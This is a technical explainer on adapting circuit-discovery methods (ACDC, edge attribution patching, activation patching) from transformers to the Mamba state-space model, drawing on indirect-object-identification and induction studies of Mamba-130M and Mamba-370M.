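# Adapting automated circuit discovery and edge attribution patching to Mamba

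## What Mamba is and what a circuit search does

Mamba is a language model that Gu and Dao (2023) introduced in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Both kinds of model read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses attention, its core mechanism, to draw on all of them for each prediction. Mamba is recurrent and does not use attention. Each new token updates a memory of fixed size, and the model can use earlier text only through that memory.

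Most tools for studying the internals of language models are built around attention. Mechanistic interpretability examines a trained network's internals to work out which algorithms it runs. One of its standard results is a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Programs that search for circuits automatically date from 2023 and were written for transformers, with attention heads as the main parts to connect. It is unclear how much of these tools still applies to a model without attention heads. The question matters beyond one research model, since *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the later Mamba-2, lists Jamba, Falcon-Mamba, RecurrentGemma and Zamba among the state-space and hybrid models now available at scale.

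### What attention heads do in a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is a plain sum (layer numbers start at 0):

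residual stream at token t, entering layer L = embedding of token t + contribution of layer 0 + … + contribution of layer L−1

The residual stream does no processing, and layers pass information to each other only through it. Layer 20 can read what layer 3 adds unless a layer in between cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, we can also treat any two layers as directly connected, however far apart, and remove one layer's term while leaving the others unchanged. Circuit searches rely heavily on this property.

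Most of a transformer works on one token position at a time, but attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and every earlier one, giving larger weights to better matches. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and the values determine what the head moves. Without attention heads, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

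Each layer has several heads that operate independently. Each head adds its own output to the stream, so a researcher can treat it as a separate part with its own function.

The best-understood job of attention heads in a transformer is induction, which takes two heads. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" once and "Harry" again some hundred tokens later, a good model predicts "Potter" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gives the general rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that the token that followed A last time will follow it again.

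1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information from each token to the one after it. The residual stream at "Potter" now holds a record that "Harry" came just before.
2. An induction head, in a later layer, is at work on the second "Harry". Its query looks for positions whose record of the preceding token matches "Harry", and it finds the position of "Potter".
3. The induction head copies "Potter" from there to the current position, which raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token.

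Without the first head's shifted record, the second head's search for "Harry" would find the earlier "Harry" instead of the token after it. The mechanism doesn't depend on having learned that "Potter" tends to follow "Harry". Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where such knowledge doesn't help.

Mamba can do induction too. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on an induction task with sequences of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on longer sequences. Mamba's accuracy stayed perfect up to 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length, while no other design stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. They could test the attention models only up to 16,384 tokens because they ran out of memory. Some other mechanism in Mamba must therefore do what the two heads do.

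### One Mamba layer, step by step

Like a transformer, Mamba has a residual stream that its layers read from and add to. A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward blocks, while Mamba repeats a single kind of layer. The steps below follow Danielle Ensign and Gonçalo Paulo's code walk-through for interpretability researchers in *Ophiology* (2024), with the sizes of the 370-million-parameter model. The vector r_t, which has 1,024 numbers, is the residual stream at token t after the layer has normalised it, that is, rescaled it to a standard size.

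1. **Projection.** One matrix expands r_t to 2,048 numbers, the layer's channels. The result is the convolution input, u_t = W_in r_t. A second matrix makes another expanded copy of r_t for the skip branch.
2. **Short convolution.** In each channel, a filter of four learned weights mixes the current value with the three before it: w_0 u_t + w_(−1) u_(t−1) + w_(−2) u_(t−2) + w_(−3) u_(t−3), plus a constant. Channels do not mix here. The weights for one relative position, taken over all channels, form a convolution slice, so slice 0 reads the present token and slice −1 the token before.
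3. **Activation.** The layer applies the function SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z) to each channel. The result is the SSM input, x_t.
4. **State space model (SSM).** The recurrent part of the layer reads x_t, updates its hidden state h_t and gives an output y_t.
5. **Skip branch.** The second copy from step 1 has bypassed the convolution and the SSM. It goes through SiLU as well, which gives g_t, and the layer multiplies y_t by g_t channel by channel. A channel where g_t is near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever the SSM has found.
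6. **Projection back.** A last matrix reduces the product to 1,024 numbers. This vector is the layer contribution, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

Step 4 holds the memory. The SSM follows two equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

The first equation is the recurrence, which keeps part of the old state, h_(t−1), and adds information from the new input. The second reads the state out. The term D x_t passes the current input to the output without going through the state; Gu and Dao leave it out of their equations, but the code includes it. Each of the 2,048 channels has its own SSM with 16 state numbers, so one layer's state holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, however long the text. A_t is diagonal, so each state number has its own factor and the recurrence never mixes them.

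In older state space models A, B and C were constants. Mamba computes them afresh at each token from the SSM input:

Δ_t = softplus(W_Δ x_t + b_Δ), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

A_t = exp(−Δ_t exp(A_log))

B_t = Δ_t W_B x_t

C_t = W_C x_t

The matrices W, the constants b_Δ and the table A_log are learned in training. Δ_t is the step size, one positive number per channel. The name comes from control theory, where a state space model describes a system in continuous time and Δ is the interval between two readings. Because Δ_t and exp(A_log) are both positive, every factor in A_t lies between 0 and 1, so the old state can only shrink. Gu and Dao give a longer formula for B_t, but the code uses the shorter one above, which gives nearly the same result when the step is small.

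The step size governs the trade between old and new. When it is large, the factors in A_t fall towards 0 and the state starts over from the current token. When it is near 0, the factors stay close to 1, B_t almost vanishes, and the token passes by without leaving a trace. Gu and Dao work out the simplest case, with one state number per channel, A fixed at −1, B fixed at 1 and the longer formula for B_t. The recurrence then becomes

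h_t = (1 − p_t) h_(t−1) + p_t x_t, with p_t = sigmoid(a linear function of x_t),

which is the gate of a classical recurrent network: p_t is the share of the state that the new token takes over.

Gu and Dao tested how much this dependence on the input matters, using a copying task in which the tokens to remember sit at random places among filler. A model with Mamba's layer design but a constant-coefficient SSM reached 56.4% accuracy, while the same design with input-dependent coefficients reached 99.8%. The skip branch alone could not make up for the constant coefficients because it multiplies channels at one token position and does not affect what passes between positions.

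Substituting the recurrence into itself shows what the hidden state contains:

h_t = B_t x_t + A_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + A_t A_(t−1) B_(t−2) x_(t−2) + …

Each earlier token still has its own term in this sum, shrunk by every A that came after it. This is a little like attention, which also puts a weight on each earlier position, but here the weight on a token depends on all the tokens since, and the layer stores only the total. The 2,048 channels also share the coefficients W_B x_t and W_C x_t, so they do not divide into independent units, and a Mamba layer has no obvious equivalent of a transformer layer's dozen heads.

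*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) identifies two places in each Mamba layer where information can move from one position to a later one, which is called cross-token flow. The short convolution carries information between neighbouring positions, and the SSM carries it from further back. The projections, the activation and the skip branch act within one position. The convolution does much of what a previous-token head does in a transformer.

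The two main circuit studies of Mamba use x for different vectors. The equations in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) use x_t for the SSM input, after convolution and activation. Wang and colleagues write x for the convolution input, c for the SSM input and s for the SSM output. From here on, u_t is the vector entering the convolution and x_t is the vector entering the SSM, whichever study is under discussion. Through the convolution filter, a change to u_t at one token affects x_t at that token and up to three later ones, while a change to x_t does not affect the neighbouring SSM inputs in that layer.

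### Circuits and the search for them

A circuit search starts by representing the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads or whole layers. An edge connects one component's output to the input of a later component. The circuit for a behaviour is the subset of nodes and edges that is enough to produce the behaviour when all the others are ablated (knocked out).

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply an automatic circuit search to GPT-2 Small, an early transformer. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers had traced this behaviour by hand to early components that respond to the "17" and later ones that favour larger numbers. The automatic search kept 68 of the graph's some 32,000 edges, all of which the manual work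 had already found.

Conmy and colleagues also describe the routine that such studies share. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a score for how well the model does. They decide how finely to divide the model into nodes, then remove as many connections as they can without lowering the score much. The choice of nodes matters most for Mamba. Nodes can be attention heads, single neurons or components at a single token position, as long as researchers can record and replace their outputs. Mamba's residual stream provides such nodes at the level of layers without any adaptation. The difficulty begins below that level, where a transformer would have attention heads.

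To see what a part of the model contributes, researchers compare two prompts. The clean prompt is the original, such as a text that mentions "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry". The corrupted prompt makes a change that alters the right answer, such as replacing "Harry Potter" with "Harry Truman". Everything else, including length and grammar, stays the same, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the changed name.

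Activation patching uses both prompts. An activation is any intermediate vector the model computes. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one activation with its stored counterpart. If the prediction shifts from "Potter" towards "Truman", that activation carried information about the name. If the prediction doesn't change, the behaviour did not need whatever differs in that activation between the two prompts. The component that produced it may still be necessary, because patching doesn't detect work that is the same on both prompts.

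Doing this by hand for every edge is slow, and two methods automate it. Conmy and colleagues proposed ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) in April 2023. It works from the output back towards the input, patching one edge at a time and deleting each edge whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, October 2023) proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once.

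### The two models under study

Nearly everything known about circuits in the first version of Mamba comes from two small models that Gu and Dao released. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso study one of them, Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, on indirect-object identification (IOI). In this task, a sentence introduces several people and repeats all but one of their names, and the model has to supply the name that was not repeated. They chose Mamba-370M because it is the smallest Mamba that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy on their sentences.

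Wang and colleagues study induction in Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of width 768. They compare it with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer of similar size with the same tokeniser and the same training text, the Pile dataset. Gu and Dao gave Mamba twice as many layers as a transformer of similar size because a Mamba layer has about 6d² parameters, where d is the width of the residual stream, while a transformer layer (an attention block and a feed-forward block) has about 12d². Layer n in Mamba therefore corresponds roughly to layer n/2 in a comparable transformer.

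Both models use the first version of Mamba, which the equations above describe. Mamba-2 keeps the broad order of operations, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes as a local memory, a linear state update with an input-dependent decay, a multiplication and a projection. *Mamba-3* (2026) departs further by replacing the discretisation rule (the formula that turns the step size into A_t and B_t) and letting the state transitions take complex values.

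## Choose the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the score

The result of a circuit search depends on the choice of prompts, corrupted prompts and score. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's set-up for IOI in Mamba-370M illustrates each choice.

### The task and its prompts

The IOI task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small. In one example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". One can solve every such sentence by finding all the names, removing any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 Small gave a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

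A circuit search needs prompts that the model reliably gets right, because on prompts it gets wrong, the model shows little of the behaviour to trace. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose Mamba-370M with this in mind.

They also made the task harder by using prompts that introduce three people and repeat two of them, because they found two-name prompts too simple and the results from them misleading. For example, a model could get every two-name prompt right just by avoiding the last name it read, but with three names this shortcut leaves two candidates.

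Here is one of their prompts, token by token. The answer is "Martha".

| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (marker for a text boundary) | |
| 1–2 | Then · , | opening |
| 3 | Sally | name 1 |
| 4 | , | |
| 5 | Martha | name 2, the answer |
| 6 | and | |
| 7 | Edwin | name 3 |
| 8–12 | went · to · the · restaurant · . | |
| 13 | Edwin | name 4, repeats name 3 |
| 14 | and | |
| 15 | Sally | name 5, repeats name 1 |
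| 16–18 | gave · a · drink | |
| 19 | to | last token, where the model predicts the answer |

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso filled four templates from Conmy and colleagues with different names, places and objects. The templates differ only slightly. Three open with "Then,", "Afterwards" or "Friends" and use "went to" before the place. The fourth opens with "When", uses "arrived at", and has a comma where the others have a full stop.

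The four Mamba templates are so alike that they make a narrow test. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in two small transformers and found that differently worded templates of one task used different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. The circuits for IOI also depended on wording. A circuit found with the four Mamba templates may therefore not carry over to sentences built another way.

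Even the choice of words in the prompts can change the edges that a search returns. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on a copying task in five transformers and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. The circuits had different edges, but each also worked on tokens from the other frequency groups, so different edges are weak evidence of a different mechanism.

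### Five ways to corrupt a prompt

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso require a corrupted prompt to replace one name with another. The replacement must change the correct answer, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a patch had any effect. Five patterns meet both requirements. In the table, each letter stands for a name, and the comma separates the three names introduced from the two repeated.

| Clean prompt | Answer | Corrupted prompt | Answer | What changes |
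|---|---|---|---|---|
| C A B, A B | C | D A B, A B | D | name 1 becomes a new name |
| A C B, A B | C | A D B, A B | D | name 2 becomes a new name |
| A B C, A B | C | A B D, A B | D | name 3 becomes a new name |
| A B C, A B | C | A B C, A C | B | name 5 becomes another person in the prompt |
| A B C, A C | B | A B C, B C | A | name 4 becomes another person in the prompt |

The stated rule is to replace every instance of a name, but each pattern in the list changes exactly one token. Any new name replaces the answer, which appears only once. When name 4 or name 5 changes, its earlier mention stays the same.

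The two kinds of corruption trace different information. If "Martha" in the sample prompt becomes "Lucas", the sentence still repeats Edwin and Sally, and the two runs differ in the identity of the person left over. If the final "Sally" becomes "Martha" instead, the first clause is identical in both runs, and they differ in which people the second clause repeats. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, sort IOI corruptions in much the same way. They say that swapping in a new name shows where the model represents the values of names, while changing who plays which role also traces the position of the answer.

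The choice of corrupted prompt can change which components patching finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked in GPT-2 Small for three attention heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Patching with the logit difference as the score found one of the three when they changed the repeated name in the second clause, but almost every method they tried found all three when they changed the names in the first clause instead. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso accordingly report their position-by-position results separately for each corruption.

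All five corrupted prompts are still valid IOI sentences, so patching with them cannot identify the parts of Mamba that detect that a name should come next or that some names occur twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues also wanted to remove the information about repetition, so they took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

Adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens corrupts a prompt without requiring a second one, but Zhang and Nanda advise against it where a name swap is possible. In GPT-2 Small, the copying heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Noise split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the activations that steer these heads brought back the full score after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is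 complete recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. They tested only transformers, so applying the advice to Mamba is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

### Why the prompts must line up

Patching one token position at a time replaces the activation at, say, position 7 in the clean run with the activation at position 7 in the corrupted run. The two prompts must therefore also have the same number of tokens, with the same roles in the same positions. Swapping one single-token name for another guarantees this.

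Averaging over many prompts requires the templates to match each other too. If position 7 holds a name in one template and "and" in another, the average effect at position 7 is meaningless. The four templates have the same layout after their openings, but an opening that is one token longer shifts every name one position to the right. Only three of the four put the names at the same positions, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used only those three when they patched each layer at each position.

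They suggest labelling tokens by meaning instead and leave that to future work. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) built such a method for transformers in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. A schema divides each prompt into spans by role, such as "subject", and the method adds up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts. "War" and "Black Plague" can then count as the same position, although one is longer. The same method could be used on Mamba prompts, which would make it possible to include the fourth template again and to use names of several tokens.

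### The normalised logit difference

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the odds between them. GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the repeated one (e^3.5 ≈ 33), according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

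For a pair of prompts, let A be the answer to the clean prompt and B the answer to the corrupted one. The logit difference of any run is

LD = logit(A) − logit(B)

A model that does the task well has a positive LD on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. The normalised logit difference places a patched run on the scale between them:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / |LD_clean − LD_corrupted|

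Suppose the clean run has an LD of 3, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The patch has moved the LD two of the five units from the clean value to the corrupted value. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot one minus the score in their patching figures, so this patch would appear as 0.4, and high values mark the important places.

Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the same example, a patched LD of 4 gives 1.2 and a patched LD of −3 gives −0.2. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, keeps negative scores instead of rounding them up to zero, because a negative score means the intervention has pushed the LD below its value in the corrupted run.

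A patch can also get an intermediate score just by damaging the model. If the damage makes the logits of A and B equal, LD is 0 and the score, with the numbers above, is 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and recommend checking the two logits separately.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso added the absolute value in the denominator, which matters when the model is wrong. For example, if a pair has an LD of −1 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted one, the model prefers the wrong name both times. Without the absolute value, the denominator is −2. A patched run with an LD of −3, further from the right answer, would score (−3 − 1) / −2 = 2, so a search for high scores would favour edges that make the mistake worse. With the absolute value, the same run scores −2, and a run with an LD of +3 scores 1.

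On such a pair, even the unpatched clean run scores (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1, so the score rewards the right answer rather than similarity to the full model. Few pairs can be affected, because Mamba-370M is right about 96% of the time.

Small denominators remain a problem even with the absolute value. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's code handles only a denominator of exactly zero. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by 0.1, a patched run one unit above the corrupted one scores 10. Wu and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 Small with a similar ratio based on probabilities. For one sentence, the error was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more. Such extreme values came mostly from sentences on which the full model barely distinguished the two answers, although the circuit's output on those sentences was not far from the model's.

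### Accuracy, probability and KL divergence

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose the normalised logit difference on the advice of Zhang and Nanda, who compared it with rival scores.

Accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right, is easy to understand but coarse. A patch that lowers the LD from 3 to 1 leaves A ahead of B, so accuracy may not change. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that accuracy can also overstate a component's importance. If many components each contribute a little, the one that happens to push the model past the threshold looks like the only one that matters. They still consider accuracy a good fit for checking a finished circuit.

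The probability of the right answer is continuous, but it depends exponentially on the logits. Raising one logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where the model started. Using probability as the score can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the right name's logit. Zhang and Nanda copied clean activations into a corrupted run, where the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and they missed one of the two heads, though they found both with the logit difference. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patch in the other direction, from corrupted into clean, where the right name starts out likely, so they should have less of this problem. They use a probability in one test, where they set a layer's contribution to zero and so have no corrupted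 answer whose logit they could subtract.

The logit difference also cancels out contributions that raise every name's logit equally, so it isolates the choice between names. Apart from the final normalisation, it is close to a sum of the contributions to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda make that argument for transformers, and it applies to Mamba because Mamba has the same kind of stream.

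The main rival is the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output with the circuit's:

KL = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

P is the full model's probability and Q is the circuit's. KL is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise, so any departure from the full model counts against the circuit, even one that improves its answers. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL. They measured how well ACDC recovered the edges of the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL and 0.589 with the logit difference. Runs using the logit difference also failed to recover the heads that work against the answer, and runs using KL recovered them only at very small thresholds. In one early run that maximised the logit difference, it fluctuated between 1.5 and 5.0 as ACDC removed edges, compared with about 3.55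 for the known circuit.

KL has drawbacks too. It responds to changes in the probability of every token, including many that have nothing to do with names. Wu and colleagues also found that it can become infinite when rounding turns a tiny probability into exactly zero, which happened in Pythia-160M. Recent papers still use different scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap between clean and corrupted logit differences the canonical statistic for IOI-style work, while *MechRL* (2026) uses a KL score rescaled to run from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for a perfect match. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ask how Mamba picks one name over another. The logit difference suits that question better than KL, but it makes them more likely to miss components that oppose the answer.

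### When to stop removing edges

The search also needs a target, because almost every edge makes some small difference. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso look for the fewest edges that keep accuracy at 85% or higher. They rank all edges by estimated importance, keep the top ones, give the rest their corrupted values and measure accuracy. They then try fewer edges if accuracy is at least 85% and more if it is lower, halving the range of possible edge counts each time.

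The ranking and the stopping rule use different scores. Ranking by gradients needs a score that responds to small changes, which accuracy does not. The stopping rule uses accuracy because it gives a target that is easy to interpret.

The 85% target is a judgement, about 11 points below the full model's accuracy, and a different target would give a circuit of a different size. Heimersheim and Nanda defend partial targets in general, because they consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than 90% with 10%. The search finds the fewest edges only when they are added in ranked order, so another combination might do as well with fewer. Halving the range also assumes that accuracy rises steadily as edges are added back, which isn't guaranteed.

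An average can also hide differences in a circuit's accuracy across corruptions. If the five corruptions are equally common, a circuit that is right every time on four of them and 25% of the time on the fifth still averages 85%.

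## Draw the model as a graph without attention heads

In a transformer, the attention heads determine most of the graph that ACDC and edge attribution patching search. Mamba has no attention heads, so the simplest graph for it is much coarser.

### The graph of a transformer

Conmy and colleagues build their graph of GPT-2 Small from the embedding, 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), 12 feed-forward blocks (MLPs) and an output node. Each head reads the residual stream separately for its query, key and value, so three edges can run from one head to a later one, and a search can keep one and delete the others. In induction, for example, the previous-token head feeds the key of the induction head. A single edge would not show whether the earlier head helps to find the right position or supplies what the later head copies.

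Each component also has an edge to every later input. Conmy and colleagues point out that this is partly a choice, since the model's code only keeps a running sum. Long edges let a search distinguish a component's direct effect on a later one from effects that pass through the components in between. Evidence suggests that heads also communicate over such distances. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 Small and found 1,051 that passed its statistical test. Their median length was five layers, compared with four for all the pairs tested.

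GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if we count one from every component to every later input. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923, which is 432 more. That difference matches the number of links from each head's query, key and value inputs to the head itself (3 × 144). About 88% of the 32,491 edges join one head to another. Without the heads, only 91 edges would remain among the embedding, the MLPs and the output.

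### The graph of Mamba-370M

A Mamba layer has no heads and no separate MLP. It reads the residual stream once, and the same vector supplies the convolution, the SSM and the skip branch. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore make each of the 48 layers a single node and add the embedding and the output, which is the residual stream after the last layer. The graph then has these edges:

| Edges | Number |
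|---|---|
| embedding to a layer | 48 |
| layer to a later layer | 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 |
| layer to the output | 48 |
| embedding to the output | 1 |
| total | 1,225 |

Exactly one edge connects each pair of the 50 nodes, so 50 × 49 / 2 gives the same total. GPT-2 Small's graph has about 27 times as many edges, although Mamba-370M has roughly three times as many parameters.

Mamba's graph has only 1,225 edges because each node is a whole layer, not because Mamba is the simpler model. If each attention block and each MLP in GPT-2 Small were one node with one input, its graph would have 26 nodes and 325 edges. Searching Mamba's graph is quick, but an edge such as "layer 15 to layer 39" doesn't show which parts of layer 39 use the information.

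### Patching one edge

To test the edge from layer i to layer j, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso change what layer j reads:

patched input_j = input_j − output_i + corrupted output_i

Here output_i is layer i's contribution to the residual stream, and the corrupted version comes from an earlier run on the corrupted prompt. The formula works because the stream is a sum. For example, if the embedding adds 2 to one of the stream's 1,024 numbers, layer 0 adds 1 and layer 1 adds −3, then layer 2's input is 0. If layer 1 adds 4 on the corrupted prompt, patching the edge from layer 1 to layer 2 changes that input to 0 − (−3) + 4 = 7, the same as 2 + 1 + 4.

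The subtraction uses layer i's output from the current run, not a stored clean value. Once a search has patched several edges, layer i may be reading corrupted inputs, so its output may have changed, and subtracting the clean value would leave a remainder.

The code must also patch a copy of layer j's input. In the software Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use, that input is the residual stream itself, so overwriting it would change what every later layer reads. Their code clones the stream, patches the clone and gives it only to layer j. In the example, layer 3 still reads the original −3 from layer 1. It also reads layer 2's contribution, which the patch may have changed, so the corruption can reach layer 3 indirectly.

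The patch still has one side effect on the other contributions to layer j's input. Layer j normalises its input after the patch, so if the replacement makes the input vector larger, those contributions become smaller.

### Edges at a single token

The basic patch replaces layer i's contribution at every token of the prompt. A positional edge covers only one token, so patching an edge at position 5, for example, applies the same subtraction there and leaves the other positions unchanged. The 20-token prompt about Sally, Martha and Edwin has 1,225 × 20 = 24,500 positional edges.

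The model's answer depends on the output node only at the last token, so the 49 edges into the output can be left out at the other 19 positions, which removes 931 edges. Edges into layer 47, the last layer, can still affect the answer from earlier tokens because that layer's convolution and SSM can carry information forward.

The choice of corrupted prompt rules out more edges. Mamba reads from left to right, so the clean and corrupted runs are identical up to the first token that differs. If the corruption changes the last name, at position 15, patching any edge at positions 0 to 14 replaces a vector with itself. Only 5,929 edges, all at the last five positions, can have an effect.

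Including token positions in the graph is useful because a component can have different functions at different tokens. Conmy and colleagues left positions out for a task on Python documentation because the long prompts would have slowed the search. Earlier researchers had found by hand that one attention head in that circuit had two functions at different positions. The automatic search recovered the head but could not separate its functions. A whole Mamba layer, which does the work of both attention and an MLP, seems at least as likely to have several functions.

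### What happens inside a node

A positional edge connects two nodes at the same token, so no edge leads from "Martha" at position 5 to the last token at position 19, although the model needs information from "Martha" to answer there. Information moves between tokens only inside the layer nodes, through the convolution or the SSM. A 20-token prompt has 190 pairs of an earlier and a later token, so the 48 layers have 9,120 possible movements between tokens, none of which appears in the graph. Transformer graphs can include such movements. Haklay and colleagues' positional graph for GPT-2 Small, with edges between tokens for queries, keys and values, has about 593,000 edges on IOI prompts.

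Suppose layer 20 is a single node that uses the name at position 5 both to refine the vector there and to store the name for later tokens. These uses depend on the same incoming edges, so corrupting those edges disrupts both, and a search cannot keep one and remove the other. Researchers who want to separate them have to split the node into its internal parts.

### Separate edges for the parts of a layer

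The easiest way to draw the graph is to follow the layer's design. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso add edges for each convolution slice, the SSM and the skip branch.

The convolution slices suit this treatment well. Before the activation function, the convolution's output is a sum with one term per slice, so a slice can be patched just like a layer contribution:

patched convolution output_t = convolution output_t − w_(−1) u_(t−1) + w_(−1) × corrupted u_(t−1)

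This replaces what token t receives from the token before it and leaves the rest unchanged. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the weights of slice −3 are always zero in Mamba-370M, which they attribute to a probable bug in Mamba's training code. That leaves three slices, so each layer gains at most five edges and the whole model at most 240. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used these edges without positions when they ran ACDC on a graph that edge attribution patching had already pruned.

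The other parts are less separable. The convolution feeds the SSM, so corrupting the whole SSM input overrides any clean slice. The skip branch multiplies the SSM's output, so the effects of corrupting each one do not sum to the effect of corrupting both. Suppose corruption changes one channel's SSM output from 2 to 3 and its skip value from 1 to 2. The product starts at 2. Replacing only the SSM output raises it by 1, replacing only the skip value raises it by 2, and replacing both raises it by 4. Each edge's score therefore depends on whether the search has already removed the other.

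A slice edge shows whether information came from one token back or two, but the SSM edge doesn't show which position its information came from. A search with these edges can show that layer 39's SSM is needed, but not whether it carried the name from position 5 or position 7.

### Edges between pairs of tokens

The hidden state is a sum with one term per token read so far, so the SSM's output at token t splits up in the same way:

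y_t = M_(t,t) x_t + M_(t,t−1) x_(t−1) + M_(t,t−2) x_(t−2) + … + D x_t

with M_(t,s) = C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1) B_s

In each channel, M_(t,s) is one number, the weight of source token s in the output at token t. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) sets chosen weights to zero, which cuts the paths between the corresponding pairs of tokens inside a layer's SSM and leaves all other pairs connected.

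Endy and colleagues tested the method on factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", using 672 facts that all the compared models completed correctly. The models included several sizes of Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. For each sentence, they cut the paths to the last token from one group of tokens: the subject ("Beats Music"), the relation ("is owned by"), the first token or the last token itself. They did this in nine consecutive layers at a time, moved this window through the model and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed.

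Cutting off the subject lowered that probability in every model, mainly when the window covered layers somewhat past the middle. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were about 70% of the way through. The relation mattered in GPT-2's earliest layers but only in the later layers of Mamba and Mamba-2. GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token, unlike the Mamba models.

Endy and colleagues also sorted channels by how slowly their state fades. Cutting only the slowest-fading third had nearly the same effect as cutting all the channels, while cutting the fastest-fading third did almost nothing. A graph could therefore divide a layer into a few groups of channels by decay rate, which would take far less computation than treating its 2,048 channels separately. They call this evidence correlational, and they tested only factual recall.

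Cutting the connections between pairs of tokens requires the weights M_(t,s), whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length. Mamba is fast because it never computes them, and Endy and colleagues had to rewrite Mamba-2's SSM layer to construct them. It is also hard to find which layer matters this way. Cutting a single layer may have little effect when several layers carry the same information, but cutting a wide window of layers doesn't show which one matters. A window of nine layers is 37.5% of the smallest Mamba, and cutting that many hurt the small models much more than the large ones.

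Setting a weight to zero can also have effects that are hard to interpret. In Mamba, cutting the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result. They acknowledge that the model never runs with such cuts in normal use, so some of the measured changes may be artifacts of the intervention.

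The convolution causes the most serious problem for circuit work. The weight M_(t,s) applies to the SSM input x_s, which contains information from the tokens before s. In "Beats Music is owned by", slice −1 adds part of "Music" to the SSM input at "is". Cutting the subject's two positions does not remove that copy. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain the role of the convolution or the skip branch. The cut token also keeps some influence through its A, which still determines how much of the earlier text the state forgets.

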